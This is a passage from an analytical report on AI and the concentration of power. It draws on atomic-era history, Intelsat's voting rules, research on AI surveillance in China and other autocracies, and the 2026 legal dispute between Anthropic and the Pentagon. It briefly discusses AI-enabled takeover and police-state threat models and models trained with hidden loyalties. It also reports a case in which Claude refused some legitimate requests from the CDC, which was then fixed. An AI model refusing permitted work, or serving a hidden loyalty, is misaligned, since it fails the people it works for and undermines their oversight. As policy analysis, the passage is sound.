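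Someone who joins an AI project only because a hostile army may be ahead could end up in the same position. They might not learn that the army has given up until years later, when the project would already be serving other purposes. They would be wise to decide in advance what evidence would justify leaving. The case does not show that joining was foolish, because a German bomb in 1944 would have vindicated everyone who joined.

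Partners who develop a powerful technology together may not share control of it for long, even if they are democratic allies, as Britain learned with the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States agreed not to use the bomb against another country without each other's consent, and British scientists moved to Los Alamos to work on it. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that stopped nearly all sharing of atomic information with foreign countries. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

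### Why the United States did not use its monopoly to rule

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb between August 1945 and August 1949, and it did not use the bomb to disarm or govern its rivals. This is weak evidence that a democracy can be trusted with a monopoly on AGI, because the atomic monopoly conferred much less power than people imagined at the time. Declassified figures put the American stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and a crew of about forty men needed two days to assemble each one.

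In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Stalin does not seem to have felt helpless, since he blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948. The Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

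Conscience and law also played a part. In July 1948 President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, who headed the civilian commission that held them, wrote in his diary that Truman did not regard the bomb as an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. It is hard to tell how much this restraint mattered, since even a ruthless president would have had trouble conquering the Soviet Union with a few dozen bombs.

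Atomic bombs could destroy cities, but an American world government would also have needed millions of soldiers and officials abroad to collect taxes, read mail and arrest local leaders. The American public wanted its soldiers home. Advanced AI might do the work of those soldiers and officials, which would remove the practical obstacles of the 1940s and leave only the scruples of whoever was in charge as a restraint. The American case barely tested whether such scruples would hold.

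### Russell's proposal to force world control

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons, argued that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if necessary. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs, and that a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than a war in which only one side had them. He also thought the Soviet Union would probably give in to the threat. He later denied holding this view, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

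Russell's argument closely resembles the case for rushing to build a benevolent singleton, in which a short lead is the last chance to impose a lasting peace. Russell's weakest premise was that the Soviet Union would give in. If it had refused, the United States would have had to back down or start a war that, by the Harmon committee's estimate, atomic bombs alone could not win. Russell could not have known this, because the size of the stockpile was secret. The nuclear war he feared has not happened in the 77 years since the monopoly ended, though Cold War near misses suggest luck may have helped.

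### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by Lilienthal, working for a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any government found doing such work itself would be breaking the rules, and the others would have time to react. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account that draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and therefore on the Soviet Union's willingness to take part.

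Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and barred any country from vetoing it. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then discuss how to check compliance.

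Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners and stopped its own bomb programme while the United States stayed armed and could keep saying the inspections were inadequate. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union, a closed country, was making some. Even if both sides had been honest, the United States could have rearmed faster because it already knew how to build a bomb.

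Negotiations over the Baruch Plan continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch proposed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that it "can be tenuous and cynical". Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and might have refused any plan that let in inspectors. Still, the failure should worry anyone who expects China to accept an American promise to share control of AGI later, because Baruch asked the Soviet Union to trust a similar promise.

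### How long the monopoly lasted

In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had given them the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and they copied it. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage shortened the American monopoly by perhaps two years.

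Even with the atomic bomb's design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a thief with stolen model weights would need only enough chips. On the other hand, an extra two years' lead made little difference to the world order in the 1940s, but it could decide the world order during an intelligence explosion.

### How totalitarian regimes ended or softened

The history of totalitarian states is better evidence about governing, because these states ruled their own people in great detail. Caplan claims that changes of leader and comparison with freer countries weakened them, but this claim covers only a small number of cases.

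Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. Officers tried and failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, and the regime fought on for ten more months. Its defeat shows the value of outside powers, even tyrannical ones, because the Soviet army did most of the fighting against the German army. Similarly, communist Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. The Nazi case provides no evidence about succession, because the admiral whom Hitler named as his successor governed for only about three weeks.

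The Soviet Union quickly became less repressive after Stalin died in March 1953. Within the month, his successors announced an amnesty for more than a million prisoners, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced some of Stalin's crimes to a closed party congress. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Joseph Torigian, who wrote a book on the Soviet and Chinese successions, describes how hard it was to stay on good terms with a suspicious leader who kept changing his mind. People who had survived such a leader had a selfish reason to stop anyone from gaining the same power over them, whereas envy of the West does not explain why they changed course so quickly.

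Comparison with other countries seems to have mattered more in the Soviet Union's later years. Mikhail Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he became leader in 1985. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia out of the Soviet Union, wrote that seeing the full shelves of a Texas supermarket in 1989 made him despair for his own people.

China fits both parts of Caplan's claim. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's most radical allies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978, just before the party adopted his economic reforms. Vietnam announced market reforms in December 1986, five months after the death of its long-serving leader Le Duan.

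But in China and Vietnam the ruling party kept its power. The Chinese army crushed the protests of 1989, and two years later a visitor reported in The New York Review of Books that the demonstrators were in prison, silent or abroad, while the Soviet party was close to extinction. Communist parties also survived in Laos, Cuba and North Korea (Dimitrov 2013, *Understanding Communist Collapse and Resilience*). Levitsky and Way (2022) find that regimes born of violent social revolution are unusually durable. Soviet communism lasted 74 years, and the revolutionary regimes in China, Cuba and Vietnam have each lasted more than six decades. The parties' monopoly of power outlasted the worst terror, which may have been brief. New leaders changed how the party used its power more often than they ended it.

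North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan. Kim Il Sung died in 1994 and his son Kim Jong Il in 2011, and neither succession softened the regime much. The first came just before a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that political prison camps still held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. Kim Jong Un, the present ruler, had seen a freer and richer country when he went to school in Switzerland, yet he had his uncle executed two years after taking power.

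In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, one reader suggests that a dictator removes everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, leaving only milder people to succeed him. A family dynasty might avoid this because the founder can raise an equally brutal heir, though another reader doubts that sons reliably turn out as brutal. A simpler explanation for why North Korea has not reformed is that Kim Jong Un's claim to rule comes from his grandfather, and reform would invite comparison with South Korea, which could absorb the North as West Germany absorbed East Germany in 1990. Unlike Khrushchev, Kim had little to gain from attacking his predecessor.

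The North Korean government seems to agree with Caplan that comparison with the outside world threatens its rule, since a 2020 law makes distributing South Korean films punishable by death. Isolation has also made the country very poor, as Caplan would expect. But the regime is still hard to remove, because China protects it, its artillery can reach Seoul, and it has had nuclear weapons since 2006.

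These cases support a weaker claim than Caplan's. A succession gives a regime a chance to soften, and the heirs take it if they expect to be safer or richer afterwards. The sample is small, and the communist regimes copied and supported one another, so they are not independent tests. All the regimes depended on mortal leaders and human police, and none ruled the world, so they cannot show how long an AI-run police state would last.

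### Intelsat and its temporary rules

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that was the model for Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project, is a more hopeful precedent. The United States led the world in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose partners because it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and did not want the telephone company AT&T to own a system that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

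The first agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Its annex gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5%. Shares followed expected telephone traffic, which favoured rich countries. The Europeans did not object to weighted voting as such. Britain took the International Monetary Fund as a model (Slotten, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, 2015).

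The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen important matters, such as budgets and large contracts, a decision needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% at the start. Nothing could pass without the Americans, but on these matters they also needed some European votes. For certain urgent matters, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after sixty days. This was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them alone. Countries that joined later could never hold more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

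These rules were supposed to be temporary. The members aimed to have permanent ones in force by 1 January 1970, but the old rules would continue until they were replaced, so the United States had a reason to delay. Governments finished the new agreement in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late. INTELSAT (1971) limited each member of the governing board to 40% of the votes. That was still enough to block the two-thirds majority needed for important decisions, but a proposal could also pass if all but three board members supported it, whatever their shares, so the United States lost its absolute veto. Comsat, the American company that had run the system, also had to hand over its management by 1979.

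Intelsat achieved most of what its founders wanted. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But the benefits were less equal than the treaty suggested. By 1972 the United States had supplied 52% of the capital, while American firms had received 92% of the spending. American conditions on launching European communications satellites also helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which they approved in 1973. A leading partner that uses its position too freely may turn its allies into competitors.

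Intelsat shows that a leading country can accept temporary rules and later give up some control, but the stakes were much lower than they would be with AGI. Holding a majority of its votes did not give anyone military supremacy, and armed forces had their own satellites. A dissatisfied member could leave on three months' notice and still make telephone calls by cable. Above all, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the other members could wait for better terms. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's advantage might grow every month, and by the time the temporary rules expired the leader might no longer need anyone's consent. America's allies have more bargaining power than in 1964 because American AI companies depend on the allies' chipmaking machines, and the best time to demand permanent voting rights is before that dependence ends.

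## Studies of governments that use AI for surveillance

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) note in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that most dictatorships could never build a spy network as large as East Germany's. Governments now buy AI that does part of the work of such a network, so researchers can begin to measure what happens when a regime needs fewer people for surveillance.

### Recordings that no longer need a viewer

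Police have long been able to collect more information than they could examine. A city with 10,000 street cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it would take 30,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Most recordings stay unwatched unless someone reports a crime, which gives some protection to people the police don't suspect. Facial-recognition software removes that protection because it can search every recording for every face. Once a government has paid for the cameras and computers, following one more person costs very little.

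The Windows on Theory post on mass surveillance, by an OpenAI researcher, cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify anonymous people from unstructured data on a large scale. It also describes a hypothetical tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. A human inspector who reads the news might notice that the agency was targeting them, but an AI agent that sees only its own case might not, so it could help persecute people even if it would refuse to do so knowingly.

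### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed measurements come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of records. News reports covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. A government database of about three million contracts included 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies. Software registrations showed what those companies produced. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

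Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their prefecture (an area smaller than a province). When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures usually vary, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to protests rather than preparing for them.

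A factory closure or a property boom might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can keep people off the streets but seems unlikely to make police buy software three months later. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements for the combinations that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers then looked only at the unrest that these combinations predicted. Purchases still rose afterwards, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases, which supports the idea that weather affected them only through protests.

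It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy the most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly places reacted to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. A one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of security AI. In a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which would make sense if recordings are of little use without software to search them.

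The size of this effect is very uncertain. In the simplest calculation, the data fit a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, and the departments that bought the most may also have been better at suppressing protest in other ways. Some checks make this less likely. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and neither past unrest nor local officials' chances of promotion explained the pattern. Censorship could also distort the count of protests, although earlier research found that Chinese censors generally left reports of local unrest alone.

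Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence for Forethought's argument that AI will make rulers less dependent on people. But the change was modest, and desk officers can still warn suspects or leak files.

### How repression paid for better software

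A company that won its first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Security agencies pay their suppliers and can also give them access to huge collections of video. A company can then use what it learns from police footage to build a system for shops. Companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest generally increased their output less. A security contract also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting.

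In facial recognition, repression and innovation therefore supported each other. Unrest led the police to buy software, police money and data helped companies improve it, and better software made the next protest easier to prevent. This counts against the hope, which Caplan's history partly supports, that a closed and repressive state will fall behind its freer neighbours.

The pattern may not hold for technology in general. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs the benefit of surveillance data against the damage that censorship and surveillance can do to research. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial-recognition companies, but they could not determine whether engineers and money had left other fields. They also do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

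### Exports of surveillance AI

A government that cannot develop these tools can buy them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced technology. American exports showed no such bias. The list relies heavily on company announcements, so it probably misses secret sales. It gives prices for only about 5% of the deals.

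Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a purchase that year. Their imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in their roads and buildings did not. Mature democracies did not buy more of the technology from China when their citizens protested.

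Among autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one of 21 later became a full democracy, compared with five of 23 among those that imported little. If the imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. The quality of elections also declined more in countries that imported heavily during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the software caused the decline. A ruler determined to crush his opponents may both rig elections and buy cameras. Elections also tended to get worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest, although that result is less certain.

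Exports like these would help a single government control the world only if the supplier could still command the systems after selling them, and trade records do not show whether it can.

### Whether digital repression keeps regimes in power

A regime that faces fewer protests will not necessarily last longer. Frantz and colleagues studied both protests and regime survival in dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. Their index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of six practices, including censoring and monitoring social media and shutting down the internet. The index covers methods much cruder than AI, and a government can score highly with hardly any technical skill. A one-point rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of an anti-government protest in a given year, which averaged 58%, by 4 to 6 percentage points.

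In Cambodia, thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and gave itself more power over telephone companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force, so digital repression may explain only part of the decline.

Torture and political killings tended to increase when dictatorships increased their digital repression. Frantz and colleagues suggest that surveillance helps the police identify whom to seize, so they can avoid the public anger that indiscriminate violence provokes. According to press reports, the Egyptian government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it found to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

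The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weak. A dictatorship that scored one point higher on the index was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. If that difference were real and constant, it would raise a regime's expected life from about 27 years to about 42. But the difference nearly vanished when Frantz and colleagues tested whether the same regime became safer after increasing its digital repression. Other statistical methods did not clearly confirm the difference between regimes either. Perhaps stable regimes find it easier to build up digital controls. Only 41 regimes collapsed during the period, so the study could also have missed a real effect.

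The same researchers were more confident when they wrote for a wider audience. According to a summary in Democracy Digest, they argue that digital tools have made dictatorships more durable. They compare a typical rule of about ten years between 1946 and 2000 with nearly 25 years since 2000. But the Cold War had ended by 2000 and coups had become rarer, so the comparison alone is weak evidence of technology's effect.

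Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, point out that insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, often in coups, while most research on digital repression concerns the general public. A regime can also use digital tools against insiders. For example, Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online, which helps the central government monitor its own officials. A study of street protests cannot show whether such monitoring would prevent a military coup.

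Political Violence at Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) emphasises that governments and their opponents each act on what they expect the other to do. A fall in protests could mean that people have either given up or switched to methods researchers do not count. Rulers' choices matter as much as their equipment. Daminov, who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some backward ones use it heavily.

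Even a perfect study of these regimes could not show that an AI police state would be permanent. Suppose one regime has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year and another can never collapse. Over the 17 years that Frantz and colleagues studied, the first would have a 98% chance of surviving, so the two would look almost identical. Over a thousand years, the first would probably fall. The regimes studied also all used narrow AI systems under human command, and each had other independent countries around it.

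### Language models as censors and informers

The data behind these results end by 2021, before governments could use chatbots like ChatGPT. Older censorship software mostly searched for forbidden words, and people evaded it with puns and nicknames. A language model can detect a complaint that contains no forbidden word, or summarise what thousands of people are saying about a local official.

So far the public evidence consists of individual cases. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a social-media monitoring tool. The users claimed the tool sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. The following month, journalists described a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive Chinese posts. The examples included complaints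 about rural poverty and police who extorted money from business owners. The journalists could not establish who built the system. Neither case shows how well the software worked or whether it reduced dissent.

### Democracies and the limits of their laws

Democracies use digital repression too, though much less than dictatorships do. Frantz and colleagues found that it had increased in both since 2000, but that democracies used it less than their technical capacity would allow. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that uses similar data, reports that elected governments adopt the practices of autocracies under certain conditions. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites both British government guidance on live facial recognition and research on the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. British police compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and in 2025 the government promoted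 this as a way to catch dangerous offenders.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force revised its rules and later resumed using the technology. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. But the Act does not cover national security, so an intelligence service can fall outside the ban.

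In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. For decades, courts held that it did not cover information people had given to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, requiring a warrant for a week or more of someone's past phone locations. It observed that such tracking is remarkably cheap and easy compared with older methods. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Baltimore, where planes had photographed most of the city by day and police could trace people's movements from the pictures. Both courts recognised that many harmless observations can become a serious intrusion once someone can combine them cheaply.

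American agencies can avoid some of these limits by buying data. Companies sell information about people's locations and habits, and a report the US government released in 2023 acknowledged that intelligence agencies buy a great deal of it. The law has focused more on how agencies obtain information than on how they use it. That mattered less when analysts could read only a small part of what they held. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US Department of War, the subject of a wider dispute, rules out using the company's models for domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of commercial data about Americans.

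Legal limits also depend on someone finding out that an agency has broken them. For years the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, with the approval of a court that met in private. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the details in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. If AI had done the work of Snowden and his colleagues, fewer people could have revealed the programme.

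## Disputes between governments and AI developers, 2015 to 2026

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory.

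### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Musk, a founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. Musk was describing a competitor, Hassabis, who took no part in the exchange. Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, hoped it could be a neutral group working for humanity's success instead of one company's.

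OpenAI's founders found it harder to stay neutral once they worked out what AGI would cost. In early 2017 they realised that it would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough. The founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive.

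On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but that the negotiations had shown them how much it mattered to him. Their main argument, included in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, was that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

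Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In 2019 Altman became chief executive of its new for-profit arm, under the nonprofit's board. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. By then Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, and Musk had started xAI.

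The emails are better evidence of what the founders suspected than of what any of them would have done with AGI. The two sides in a lawsuit chose which messages to release, and the writers were bargaining over shares at the time. People who distrusted the leading builder founded another, people who distrusted that one founded a third, and the field became more crowded each time. Leaving to start a competitor protected against a would-be dictator because people had years to do it, but an intelligence explosion might leave them only months.

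### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic argued with the U.S. government about control. The main record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose facts both sides mostly accepted. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company obtained a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

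Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the use of AI to kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude.

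In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contracts from December to March. Meanwhile Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

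Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, and to cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

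Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That ban would have reached far beyond military work. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

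### The government's case

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier's ban adds little if an activity is already illegal, so it matters mainly where elected lawmakers have left the activity legal, and in those cases the supplier is overruling them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this view, the dispute was about who decides, and a company with worse motives could use the same power to protect its investments in a hostile country.

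Officers also need to know that their equipment will work, and an officer whose base is under attack cannot wait for a company to return a call. Michael stated under oath that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line.

The last part of the case concerned the model itself. Michael warned in his memorandum that the military would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach a model already in military use, but argued that the company could secretly train its own moral and political judgements into the next one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took this argument seriously at a hearing in May, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical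 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank allied with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI.

Forethought's work on hidden loyalties gives a state good reason to ask whom a purchased AI really obeys, whoever the supplier is. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

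### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, did not believe it was reliable enough for this work when a mistake could kill people. Anthropic could refuse on these grounds without setting military policy, just as an aircraft manufacturer can refuse to certify a plane for a dangerous manoeuvre.

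Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Agencies can already buy data about Americans legally, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance. The government was right that Anthropic was making a political judgement. Anthropic's best answer was that it was not forcing that judgement on anyone, since it had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

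The Pentagon's argument is therefore a strong reason to stop buying Claude but a much weaker reason to forbid defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and neither side's position covered anyone else. A government building a global police state could have used Claude to analyse the communications of non-Americans without breaking the limit.

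### Two courts and two laws

The government had used two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government in public. She noted that officials had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The department remained free to choose its suppliers.

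The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more deferential to the government and in April refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

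The majority held that the second law, which refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that it was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations. The majority found that the department had skipped required procedures but that this made no difference. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

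The courts read similar facts differently. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem.

The D.C. ruling could discourage developers from adopting one of the safeguards against AI-enabled coups. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, which developers have to train it to do. If any trained tendency to refuse can count as a supply-chain risk, developers who want government contracts have a reason to leave this one out. The court did not consider refusals of illegal orders, and a future judge might treat them differently.

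On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

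### OpenAI's contract

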